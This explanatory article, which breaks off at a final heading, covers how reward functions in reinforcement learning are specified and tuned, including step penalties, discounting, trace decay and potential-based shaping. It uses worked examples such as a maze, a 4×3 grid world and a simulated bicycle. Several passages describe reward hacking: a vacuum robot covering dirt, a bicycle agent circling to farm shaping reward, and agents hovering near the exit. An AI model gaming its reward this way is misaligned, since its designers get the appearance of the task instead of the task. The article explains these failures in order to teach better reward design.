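# Why numerical reward functions are hard to specify, and the burden of tuning shaped rewards in reinforcement learning

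## What a reward function is and where its numbers come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. Instead of giving the program examples of correct decisions, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the program a number for each step it takes. A learning algorithm then changes the program's behaviour to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robots and stratospheric balloons, and AI companies use it to train language models. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) explains that the method is attractive because a designer who cannot solve a task can still write a reward function for it, since rating solutions takes less knowledge than finding them, and the program may end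 up better at the task than any person. However, the designer still has to choose numbers to express those ratings.

### States, actions and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and yields a reward. For example, a robot in a maze might reach a fork where the left corridor leads to the exit in two steps and the right corridor in four. The state is the robot's position, and the actions are its possible moves. To discourage delay, the designer sets the reward at −1 for every step, a fixed deduction called a step penalty.

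A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, for instance "left at the fork, then straight on". A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the agent passes through in one run. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and when it is close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

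With γ = 0.9, the left corridor has a return of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, and the right corridor −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 = −3.439. Going left is therefore the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return. ("Expected" means averaged over chance, which plays no part in this maze but does in most tasks.)

The designer's purpose enters this calculation only through the rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes the point with two reward functions.

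In this 2026 paper, r* stands for what the designer really prefers, and r̂ is the proxy that the agent optimizes, because real preferences are complex and hard to write down exactly. The designer usually judges the result by a separate measure of success, called the task metric, rather than by the reward used in training. For the maze robot, the task metric might be the share of runs in which it gets out within a minute.

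In a game with a score, the rules supply the numbers. For other tasks, designers usually find them by trial and error. They guess some values, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the values. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, report that experts still commonly do this. Many researchers never face the problem, Roy notes, because they test their algorithms on standard benchmarks that come with a reward function. It arises when someone builds a system for their own task.

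### Two jobs for one number

In practice a reward both defines the goal and guides the agent while it is still bad at the task. A designer who cared only about the goal could give the maze robot +1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. This is a sparse reward, which is non-zero only at rare events such as success. The goal is clear, but the reward can be very hard to learn from. Suppose the maze had ten forks in a row, each with one right and one wrong turn, and a single wrong turn ended the run. A robot choosing at random would reach the exit about once in 1,024 runs. Every other run would return 0, so the reward would not distinguish a run with nine right turns from a run with none.

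A dense reward gives feedback at most steps, such as a small bonus for each move that brings the robot nearer to the exit. Reward shaping adds rewards to guide learning, on top of those that define the goal. It can shorten training a great deal, but the agent maximizes the total reward without distinguishing rewards meant as the goal from those meant as hints. A chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces as well as for winning may learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

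Roy describes these as two demands, that the agent learn efficiently and that it end up behaving as its designers intended, and observes that they often conflict. He also explains that the effect of changing a reward is hard to foresee because rewards accumulate over time, discounting changes their weight, and the components of a reward compete with one another. For example, suppose reaching the exit gives a reward of +1 and ends the run, and the designer adds a hint of 0.01 for every step the robot spends close to the exit. At γ = 0.99, a robot that hovers by the exit forever collects a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as it would get by leaving at once. With a hint of 0.02, it would get twice as much by hovering as by leaving.

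### Which changes to the numbers are harmless

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant k does not change which policy is best. Each term of the return is multiplied by k, so the return G becomes kG, and a policy that had a higher expected return than another still does. In the maze, a penalty of −10 per step gives a return of −19 for the left corridor and −34.39 for the right, so the left is still better. The unit of reward is therefore arbitrary, like the choice between seconds and minutes when timing a race.

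This holds only if the constant multiplies every term. Many reward functions are weighted sums, and the ratios between the weights do matter. Shi and Knox describe the weights as a vector whose direction matters but whose length does not. Suppose a route planner must choose between a free road that takes 30 minutes and a toll road that takes 20 minutes and costs $4. If the reward subtracts 1 per minute and 2 per dollar, the free road scores −30 and the toll road −28, so the planner takes the toll road. Weights of 10 and 20 lead to the same choice. With weights of 1 and 3, the toll road scores −32 and the planner takes the free road.

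Adding a constant c to every reward is a more delicate matter. In an endless discounted task the new return is

(r₁ + c) + γ(r₂ + c) + γ²(r₃ + c) + … = G + c/(1 − γ).

The extra amount is the same for every policy, so their order doesn't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies this shift as a special case of potential-based shaping, a wider family of harmless changes discussed in the section on the simulated bicycle.

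In an episode, which is a run that ends after some number of steps T, adding a constant c to every reward raises the discounted sum by c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). If all episodes have the same length, this shift is still harmless. If the agent can influence the length, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

In the maze, adding 2 to every reward means that each step in a corridor earns +1. If the task continues after the robot gets out, with each step outside earning 0 before the change and 2 after it, both corridors' returns rise by the same amount, 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If the episode instead ends at the exit, the robot earns +1 for each step in the corridor and nothing afterwards, so the longer corridor has the higher return.

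| Rewards (γ = 0.9) | Left corridor, 2 steps | Right corridor, 4 steps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −1.9 | −3.439 | left |
| All rewards multiplied by 10 | −19 | −34.39 | left |
| 2 added to all rewards, time runs on after the exit | 18.1 | 16.561 | left |
| 2 added to all rewards, episode ends at the exit | 1.9 | 3.439 | right |

If the robot could also walk in circles forever, it would earn 10 in the last case, more than in either corridor. Adding 1 instead of 2 would make every reward 0 and all policies equally good. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example, a grid with −1 per step, to warn against shifting rewards in episodic tasks.

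An agent still has to find the best policy, and shifting the rewards can affect how it learns. Naik and colleagues tested the size of this effect in an endless task where, in theory, a shift should do no harm. Their agent manages a queue by accepting or rejecting arriving jobs, and each accepted job gives a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 depending on its priority. They created five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, and trained agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return to expect from each action in each state. The best policy was the same in all five versions, but the course of learning differed substantially.

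The reason is the size of the estimates. In a three-state example from the same paper, with an average reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the true values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the differences of one or two points matter for choosing an action, but the algorithm also has to learn the common offset of about 100 separately for every state, and small errors in the offset can hide those differences. When Naik and colleagues had the algorithm estimate the average reward and subtract it, Q-learning behaved much the same on all five versions. This remedy does not carry over to episodic tasks, for the reason given in the maze example.

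Shifting every reward by a constant can also help an agent learn. In a toy task with a reward of +1 at the goal only, *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) found that a shift sped up discovery of the optimal policy without changing it. An agent's value estimates typically start near zero. Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the true values below these estimates, so untried actions look better than tried ones and the agent explores them. Adding a constant has the opposite effect and makes the agent favor actions it has already tried. Even multiplying the rewards can require an adjustment in practice. For one family of algorithms, the same paper requires the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to shrink by the same factor by which the rewards grew.

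### Four difficulties in choosing the numbers

Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) warn in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that small changes in the relative values of rewards can produce very different behaviour. They attribute the difficulty of reward design mainly to four problems.

- Reward hacking is earning high reward without doing the intended task. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets its reward when its camera shows no dirt may simply cover the dirt up.
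- Reward shaping requires a balance between defining the goal and guiding the agent towards it, as with the chess program that captures pieces and loses.
- Some events seem to call for an infinite penalty. In a simulated cancer treatment the patient's death is to be avoided at any cost, but standard algorithms break down on infinite values, so the designer has to settle on some finite number.
- Several objectives may need a trade-off that nobody has ever stated, such as how many minutes of travel a dollar of toll is worth.

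When setting the penalty for a death or the value of a minute, the designer knows what is good and bad but not by how much. The vacuum cleaner's problem is different. Its reward measures whether the floor looks clean rather than whether it is clean, and changing the size of that reward would not fix this.

All four require something people are poor at supplying. Few doctors could say how many points to deduct for a death, but most could look at two courses of treatment and say which went better. Someone who sees the vacuum cleaner push dirt under a rug can prefer a run in which it didn't, even without having foreseen that behaviour. Wirth and colleagues argue for feedback without numbers because a relative judgement needs no unit, no finite substitute for infinity and no trade-off fixed in advance, and people who are not experts in reinforcement learning can give one. The person still has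 to make the trade-off with each judgement, and may do so inconsistently.

The main formats are rankings and pairwise comparisons. A ranking puts outcomes in order, and a reward that carries only such an order is an ordinal reward. A pairwise comparison identifies the better of two actions in the same state, two states or two whole trajectories. Comparing trajectories is the most widely used form and probably the easiest for the person, who can judge a finished run instead of predicting where an action will lead. However, the algorithm then has to infer which of the many steps in the better run made it better. A ranking converts easily into pairwise comparisons (five ranked outcomes yield ten pairs). Neither format records how far apart the outcomes are, but many methods still turn the judgements back into numbers by fitting a reward model, a learned function used in place of the hand-written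 reward.

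## Reaching a goal: step penalties, discounting, trace decay and length bonuses

In many tasks the agent only has to reach a goal, and the designer wants it to get there soon. Speed and reliability can conflict, because the faster way is often riskier. There are three common ways to reward speed: a step penalty, a discount factor below 1, or a length bonus, which is extra reward for a successful solution that takes fewer steps. The size of the penalty, discount factor or bonus determines how much chance of success the agent will give up to save time. The trace decay, a setting of the learning algorithm, doesn't change which policy is best, but it can determine whether the agent finds that policy.

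### Two plans and three prices for time

Suppose a robot can fetch a parcel in two ways. Plan A succeeds 90% of the time, in 40 steps. Plan B succeeds 60% of the time, in 10 steps. A failed run of either plan lasts 50 steps, the limit. The reward for success is 1, so with no reward for speed, the expected reward is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B.

Now subtract a step penalty c at every step. Plan A lasts 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 41 steps on average, and plan B lasts 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26. The expected returns are

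A: 0.9 − 41c

B: 0.6 − 26c

B is better when 15c > 0.3, which means c > 0.02. The robot then gives up 30 percentage points of success to save 15 steps, or two points per step.

With a discount factor γ and no step penalty, the reward for success is multiplied by γ³⁹ at step 40 and by γ⁹ at step 10. Plan B is better when 0.6γ⁹ > 0.9γ³⁹, which simplifies to γ³⁰ < 2/3, or γ below about 0.987. A designer who chooses a discount factor of 0.99 therefore gets plan A, while choosing 0.98 gives plan B.

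A length bonus raises the reward for succeeding after T steps to 1 + b(1 − T/50), where b sets the size of the bonus. Plan A is then worth 0.9(1 + 0.2b) = 0.9 + 0.18b, and plan B is worth 0.6(1 + 0.8b) = 0.6 + 0.48b. Plan B is worth more when b exceeds 1.

| Reward for speed | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Step penalty 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.34 | A |
| Step penalty 0.03 | −0.33 | −0.18 | B |
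| Discount factor 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.55 | A |
| Discount factor 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.50 | B |
| Length bonus, b = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.84 | A |
| Length bonus, b = 2 | 1.26 | 1.56 | B |
| Step penalty 0.01 and discount factor 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.33 | B |

The last row combines two settings. Each setting alone leaves A ahead, but the combination makes B better, so a designer who checks each number separately can still end up with the wrong plan.

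In this example, the length bonus is equivalent to a step penalty. A failed run lasts 50 steps, so the formula correctly gives it a bonus of b(1 − 50/50) = 0. Every run, successful or not, therefore receives b and loses b/50 per step. The constant b is the same for both plans, so the bonus affects their comparison only as a step penalty of b/50. The threshold of 0.02 found above corresponds to b = 1.

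The time limit also affects which plan is better. With a limit of L steps, plan A lasts 36 + 0.1L steps on average and plan B lasts 6 + 0.4L, because B fails more often and each failure uses up the full time. The threshold for the step penalty becomes 1/(100 − L), so raising the limit from 50 to 80 raises the threshold from 0.02 to 0.05. At a limit of 100, both plans last 46 steps on average, and at that limit or above, no step penalty can make B the better plan. The threshold for the discount factor stays at 0.987 whatever the limit, because a discounted reward for success does not depend on how long the failures last.

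If the robot can also give up at once for a return of 0, a step penalty above 0.6/26, or about 0.023, makes giving up the best option, because both plans then have negative returns. B is the best of the three options only when the penalty is between 0.02 and 0.023. Discounting and the length bonus avoid this problem because neither can make a return negative.

### The 4×3 grid world

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook has a well-known example of the same trade-off. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high. The top right square ends the run with +1, and the square directly below it ends the run with −1. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. The robot moves in its chosen direction 80% of the time and at right angles to it otherwise, 10% to each side (AIMA-exercises, *Exercise 17.10*). If it hits a wall or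 the edge, it stays where it is. Every step also carries a small reward, usually −0.04, as in course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020).

*Exercise 17.7* in the book is to find every step reward at which the optimal policy changes, with the hint that any fixed policy's value is linear in that reward. Without discounting, a policy's value is the chance of ending at +1, minus the chance of ending at −1, minus c times the expected number of steps. Each policy's value is therefore a straight line in c, as it was for plans A and B, and the optimal policy changes where two lines cross.

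The bottom right corner, directly below the −1 square, gives the first crossing. The robot wants to go left, but a move to the left slips upwards into −1 one time in ten. It can avoid all risk by pushing down against the edge of the grid until it happens to slip left, which takes 10 steps on average. Moving left directly takes 10/9 steps on average and ends in −1 with probability 1/9. The safe method therefore costs 80/9 extra steps, and it avoids a 1/9 chance of getting −1 instead of V, the value of the next square. The two methods are equally good when

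(80/9)c = (1/9)(V + 1), or c = (V + 1)/80.

From that next square, a robot that takes no risks needs about 10.3 steps to reach +1, so V = 1 − 10.3c. Solving for c gives 0.0221. The other thresholds come from the same kind of calculation:

| Step penalty above | Change in the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 0.0221 | In the bottom right corner, the robot moves left instead of pushing against the edge |
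| 0.0274 | Beside the −1 square, it moves up instead of pushing against the wall |
| 0.0448 | From the third square of the bottom row, it goes up past the −1 square instead of taking the long way round |
| 0.0850 | From the second square of the bottom row, it also heads for the short route |
| 1.65 | Beside the −1 square, it walks straight into −1 |

More changes occur between the last two rows. At the bottom of the table, the robot behaves like one that gives up on the parcel, because a bad ending loses less reward than the steps needed to reach a good one. If the step reward is positive, the robot avoids both exits and collects reward forever. The usual penalty of 0.04 is close to a threshold, and changing it to 0.05 would make the robot take the short route from the third square.

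### Traps

The grid world has a penalty for bad endings, but many real hazards have none because the agent just gets stuck. In *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, Koenig and Liu (2002) studied robots that can fall down a staircase or a steep slope and then never reach the goal. They assumed that reaching the goal matters most and that travel time is secondary. They compared a penalty for every action with a reward at the goal, and asked which leads to a plan that is certain to reach the goal whenever such a plan exists.

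The action penalty without discounting has this property. A trapped robot loses 1 per step forever, so a plan with any chance of getting trapped has an expected return of minus infinity, while a plan that is sure to reach the goal has a finite one. With discounting, neither reward has the property.

For example, suppose a robot is penalised 1 per step and can reach its goal by a safe corridor that takes 60 steps or a route past a staircase that takes 20, with a 10% chance of falling and being trapped forever. At γ = 0.99, being trapped forever gives a return of only −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. The safe corridor has a return of −45.3 and the staircase route −26.4, so the robot takes the stairs. With a reward of 1 at the goal instead and the same γ, the corridor is worth 0.55 and the staircase route 0.74. The discounted penalty for a run of T steps is −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which rises linearly with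 the discounted goal reward, γᵀ, so both rewards rank the routes the same way. With either one, the robot takes the stairs whenever γ is below about 0.9974.

Koenig and Liu explain the result by showing that discounting is equivalent to seeking risk. The factor γᵀ falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so a very long run is hardly worse than a long one. At γ = 0.99, an even chance of finishing in 10 or 50 steps has an expected value of 0.755, while always finishing in 30 steps, the same average length, has a value of only 0.740. Their method, selective state deletion, removes the problem and works with standard planning programs.

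With the undiscounted goal reward, the robot would also choose the safe corridor, since 1 is more than 0.9. But this reward gives the same return to a corridor of 60 steps and one of 6,000, so it doesn't favor speed even as a secondary goal. The undiscounted penalty favors both safety and speed, as long as a trapped run goes on forever. A time limit caps the penalty for getting trapped. With a limit of 400 steps, the staircase route takes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 400 = 58 steps on average, less than the corridor's 60, so the robot takes the stairs again. The same thing happened with plan B, whose failures were penalized for no more than 50 steps each.

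### Finding the goal for the first time

So far the robot has known what each plan leads to. When an agent has to learn this, the choice between a goal reward and a step penalty also affects how long it takes to find the goal. In 1991 Steven Whitehead showed that the number of steps an agent without prior knowledge needs can grow exponentially with the number of states, even if its moves always work as intended. This was puzzling because other researchers were reporting good experimental results. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that a simple change to the rewards or to the initial value estimates is enough to avoid this exponential growth.

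Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, explains the mechanism. In each state, the Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimated return. When moves are reliable and the learning rate is 1, it then replaces its estimate Q for that action by

Q = reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state).

Suppose all estimates start at 0 and only the goal gives a reward. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every update computes 0 + γ × 0 = 0, so the estimates don't record which actions the agent has tried. Since all actions have the same estimate, the agent chooses among them at random. Such a random walk can take exponentially many steps on average to reach the goal.

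With a penalty of 1 per action, the first update gives −1 + γ × 0 = −1. The action the agent tried now looks worse than an untried one, so the agent tries something else on its next visit to that state. Without discounting, −Q estimates the number of steps to the goal. This estimate starts at an optimistic 0 and rises as the agent learns that the goal is further away. Koenig shows that, with this penalty, the agent needs at most on the order of n³ steps to reach the goal, where n is the number of states, and that this bound is tight. The bound holds with or without discounting, because the two versions of the algorithm choose the same actions if they break ties in the same way.

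The alternative is to keep the goal reward and start all estimates at 1 instead of 0. The estimate for an action that does not lead to the goal then drops from 1 to γ, say 0.99, so the action again looks worse than an untried one. This also reduces the time needed to reach the goal from exponential to polynomial. Both methods work because the initial estimates are optimistic, which is also why subtracting a constant from every reward sped up exploration in the toy task described earlier.

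*Exploration with and without a Map*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, describes a state space that shows the size of the difference. The states form a line from 1 to n, with the goal at n. In each state, one action leads a step forward, and the others lead back to each of the earlier states. If the agent happens to try every backward action before the forward one, it needs (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 165 steps for ten states. No method that starts without a map can rule this out. An agent with a goal reward and zero initial estimates would walk randomly through the same ten states and need about 703,000 steps on average.

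These results count only the steps until the agent first reaches the goal, and they assume that every action always has the same effect. Lim and DeJong (2005) point out in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning* that when outcomes are random, a few unlucky ones can push the estimate for a good action below its true value. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate may then never try that action again. They prove that optimistic initial estimates combined with a small, constant learning rate keep this risk low after any single update.

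Their experiments mostly support optimistic initial estimates. In one task, an exit worth 1 is easy to reach and an exit worth 10 is hard to reach. Agents with low initial estimates quickly settled on the exit worth 1 and needed an extremely large number of trials to get away from it. Choosing actions purely at random worked better, and optimistic estimates worked best, by a margin that grew exponentially with the size of the task. In a simpler task with a single goal, however, the optimistic agent was somewhat slower than one with low but non-zero estimates, because it had to unlearn its high ones.

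A step penalty does not guarantee that initial estimates are optimistic either. *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis* (Grześ, 2010) gives an example with a penalty of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and initial estimates of −200. Even an agent that never reaches the goal has a discounted return of −100, so −200 is too pessimistic. The first update raises the estimate for the chosen action from −200 towards −1 + 0.99 × (−200) = −199. That action now looks better than the untried ones despite the penalty, so the agent repeats it and gets caught in loops. In Grześ's maze, the agent did not reach the goal once in a million steps.

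### Trace decay

After the agent first reaches the goal, the learning algorithm still has to credit the earlier decisions that led there. In basic Q-learning with a goal reward and zero initial estimates, the first success changes only the estimate for the last step. The second success along the same path changes the one before it, and so on. Plan A's first step would start getting credit on the fortieth success, and plan B's on the tenth.

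Eligibility traces speed this up. The algorithm keeps a weight, called the eligibility, for each action it has recently taken in each state. The weight is 1 for the latest action and is multiplied by γλ at every further step, where λ (lambda) is the trace decay, a number from 0 to 1. When a reward is higher or lower than predicted, the algorithm corrects all recent estimates at once, each in proportion to its eligibility. At γ = 1, a state visited 20 steps before the final one gets 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the correction if λ is 0.9, but only 0.5²⁰, or about a millionth, if λ is 0.5.

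λ belongs to the learning algorithm and not to the task. It appears nowhere in the return, so plan A stays better than plan B at every value of λ if it was better to begin with. The discount factor is different in this respect, and Grześ accordingly treats it as part of the task description. Even so, λ affects which rewards work in practice. If λ is 0.9 and γ is 1, the first success of plan A gives its opening step 0.9³⁹, or 1.6%, of the correction, while the first success of plan B gives its opening step 0.9⁹, or 39%. Early in training the agent will therefore tend to favour B, and if it explores little it may not discover that A is better. A step penalty depends less on λ, because it provides feedback at every step.

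Grześ tested this in a maze where the agent doesn't always move as intended. The agents learned with SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. He varied λ from 0 to 1 and trained the agents for 25,000 episodes, repeating each setting ten times. One reward function gave 100 at the goal, with γ = 0.99, and the other subtracted 1 at every step, with γ = 1.

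With the goal reward and zero initial estimates, agents with a high λ learned fastest at first but ended up with worse paths, most clearly when λ was above 0.5. At λ = 0.9, the general shape of the path was fixed after a few dozen episodes, and in some runs it kept its detours until the end, because the long trace had given credit to every step of an early success, including the useless ones. With the step penalty and zero initial estimates, which are optimistic in that case, results improved steadily as λ rose to 0.9. A designer who had tuned λ for one reward would have had to retune it after switching to the other.

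Part of the difference comes from optimism, because an initial estimate of 0 is optimistic under the step penalty but not under the goal reward. When Grześ started the estimates at 100 under the goal reward, higher values of λ mostly helped there too, although λ = 0.9 still led to slightly worse final paths. With the step penalty, λ = 0.9 did not worsen the final paths, so the type of reward itself also seems to matter.

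Values of λ very close to 1 did badly with both rewards. Grześ relates this to trace length, the number of steps until the eligibility falls below one billionth. At γ = 0.99 the trace lasts 29 steps for λ = 0.5, 179 for λ = 0.9 and 2,061 for λ = 1, whereas the longest path in the maze has about 100 steps. He suggests choosing λ so that the trace is roughly as long as the longest path, but calls this a guess that needs testing elsewhere.

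The result also depends on the task and other settings. In a straight line of 128 states, with few detours to learn, values of λ up to 0.9 did no lasting harm even with the goal reward and zero initial estimates. When the agent made most of its moves at random, λ hardly mattered. With a high learning rate, some agents with a high λ never finished learning because each update changed too many estimates by too much.

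### Do common planning rewards favour short plans?

Planning problems such as stacking blocks or routing deliveries usually have several sub-goals, and the designer's preferences are easy to state. A plan that satisfies more sub-goals is better, and if two plans satisfy the same number, the shorter one is better. *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) calls this ordering the natural order and compares nine training schemes with it.

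Most of the nine rewards violate the order. The simplest, a terminal reward, equals the number of sub-goals satisfied at the end of the run, regardless of the run's length. An incremental reward credits each sub-goal when the agent achieves it and removes the credit if the agent undoes it, but it doesn't favor short plans either. Discounting or a step penalty does, but can rank a shorter plan above one that satisfies more sub-goals. For example, with a step penalty of 0.01, a plan that satisfies five sub-goals in 200 steps scores 5 − 2 = 3, while a plan that satisfies four in 20 steps scores 4 − 0.2 = 3.8, so the worse plan scores higher.

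Shuhailo and colleagues propose a step penalty that shrinks over time. At step t, counted from 0, they subtract δ/(t + 1) − δ/(t + 2), where δ is smaller than any difference in quality. Over T steps, the penalties add up to δ(1 − 1/(T + 1)), which grows with T but never reaches δ. With δ = 0.5, the two plans above score 4.50 and 3.52, which is the right order. However, the scores of two equally good plans of 200 and 201 steps differ by only about 0.00001, which a learning algorithm can hardly detect. The formula is also based on the quality of the final state, whereas the natural order is based on the best state the agent reached, so the two agree only if the run ends at its best point.

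They then trained agents on nine types of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The agents used PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves the policy in small steps, and the network and other settings stayed the same throughout. The measure of success was the share of problems solved, averaged over three runs. The two simple rewards did about as well with a step penalty as without one:

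| Reward | Solved without step penalty | Solved with step penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 40.4% (± 0.4) | 39.1% (± 1.0) |
| Incremental | 39.5% (± 0.1) | 38.6% (± 1.4) |

The paper's figures don't support its description of the versions with a penalty as consistently inferior. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, and adding the penalty to the incremental reward raised the share of solved problems in five of the nine problem types. Agents trained with the shrinking penalty, which was designed to respect the natural order, solved 38.9% of problems. The highest share, 41.6%, came from a form of potential-based shaping that guides the agent with an estimate of the remaining distance, but its plans were often much longer than those from the other methods.

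The incremental reward produced the shortest plans for many problems, although nothing in its formula favours short plans. The theoretical properties of a reward were thus a poor guide to what the agents learned. The study was small, with 30 seconds of search per problem and a single learning algorithm, and Shuhailo and colleagues limit their conclusions to that setting.

### How sensitive is learning to the size of the penalty?

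In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) varied the step penalty in a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a target. They derived the reward from a language model's answers instead of writing it by hand. They asked the model which of two successive states was closer to completing the task, and fitted a score for each state to its answers. They then compared two ways of turning the scores into rewards. The direct method rewards the agent at every step with the score of the current state, and the difference method rewards it with the change in score from one state to the next.

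Both methods need a step penalty, and Lin and colleagues note that its size can be hard to choose. They tested sensitivity to the penalty using scores fitted to error-free rankings, so that mistakes by the language model could not affect the results. They subtracted penalties of several sizes and trained three agents with each. The direct method's results depended heavily on the penalty, and its agents failed to learn the task with many of the values. The difference method's learning curves were similar across penalties. Discounting rewards by a standard factor of 0.99 also worked with the difference method, while the direct method needed further tuning.

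A likely reason is that the direct method can reward waiting near the target, as the hint in the maze rewarded hovering by the exit. If the score just before the target is 0.9, waiting there is a net loss only when the penalty exceeds 0.9 per step. Under the difference method, an agent that stays put receives 0, and one that walks in a circle gains and loses equal amounts, so even a tiny penalty makes delay a net loss. The experiment used only three agents per setting and one layout, so it shows that sensitivity can be severe but gives little idea of how often that happens.

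The same study used the grid world's default reward for comparison, which is a large length bonus. It pays 1 − 0.99n/n_max for reaching the target after n steps, where n_max is the time limit, and 0 for failure. This equals 0.01 × [1 + 99(1 − n/n_max)], which is the length bonus from the two-plan example with b = 99, scaled down by a factor of 100. The threshold in that example was b = 1. Under the default reward, plan A would be worth 0.19 and plan B 0.48, and B would remain better until its chance of success fell below about 23%.

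## A simulated bicycle: shaping rewards and when they leave the task unchanged

Neither a goal reward nor a step penalty indicates which way to go, so designers often add a reward for getting closer to the goal. A simulated bicycle from 1998 is the classic example of how this can go wrong.

### Riding in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used SARSA to train an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres from the start, and one neural network kept the bicycle upright while another steered. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point,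 a result quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

To see why circling was rewarded, suppose the bicycle earns 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. On each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer and then 60 metres farther away, so it earns 60. After 17 laps it has earned 1,020, more than the 1,000 it would get for riding straight to the goal.

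Klassen reduces the problem to a short road with four positions and the goal after the fourth. Each move between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, entering the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Riding from position 1 to the goal returns −3 + 100 = 97. If a shaping reward of 3 is added for every forward move between positions, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so each trip forward and back gains 1. The bicycle can repeat this trip without limit, so the best policy is to keep riding back and forth and never reach the goal.

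Discounting can hide the fault. From position 4, the bicycle can reach the goal for an immediate reward of 100, or ride back and forth forever, earning −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on. At γ = 0.99 the endless ride is worth about 49, so the bicycle goes to the goal. At γ = 0.999 it is worth about 499, so the bicycle never does. A designer who tested the reward only at 0.99 would miss the fault, which appears once the discount factor rises above about 0.995.

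*Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* reports that about 20 years after the original experiment, a single agent trained with a later algorithm learned to ride to the target without shaping. But rewards with several hand-built terms are still in use. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), for example, trained a controller for autonomous bicycles with a reward that combines balance, speed and steering.

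### Charging for retreat

The bicycle's reward needs a charge for moving away that cancels what the agent earned by approaching. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer assigns every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi). A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward, on top of the original one, of

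F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are optimal with or without the extra reward.

One way to prove this is to add up the extra rewards along a trajectory. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, as in any telescoping sum. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to 0 as N grows, and the new return is G − Φ(s₀). The agent's choices cannot affect its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Nearly optimal policies also stay within the same margin of the optimum.

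For the road, Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well:

| Extra reward (γ = 1) | Move forward | Move back | Forward and back | Position 1 to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| 3 for each move forward | 2 | −1 | 1 | 106 |
| Potential-based | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

The potential-based reward adds 9 to the return of every route from position 1 to the goal, so a detour lowers the return by as much as it did under the original reward. The agent still gets an immediate reward for each move forward.

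As mentioned in the first section, adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of this rule. The potential is c/(γ − 1) in every state, so F = (γ − 1) × c/(γ − 1) = c.

### Other forms need knowledge of the environment

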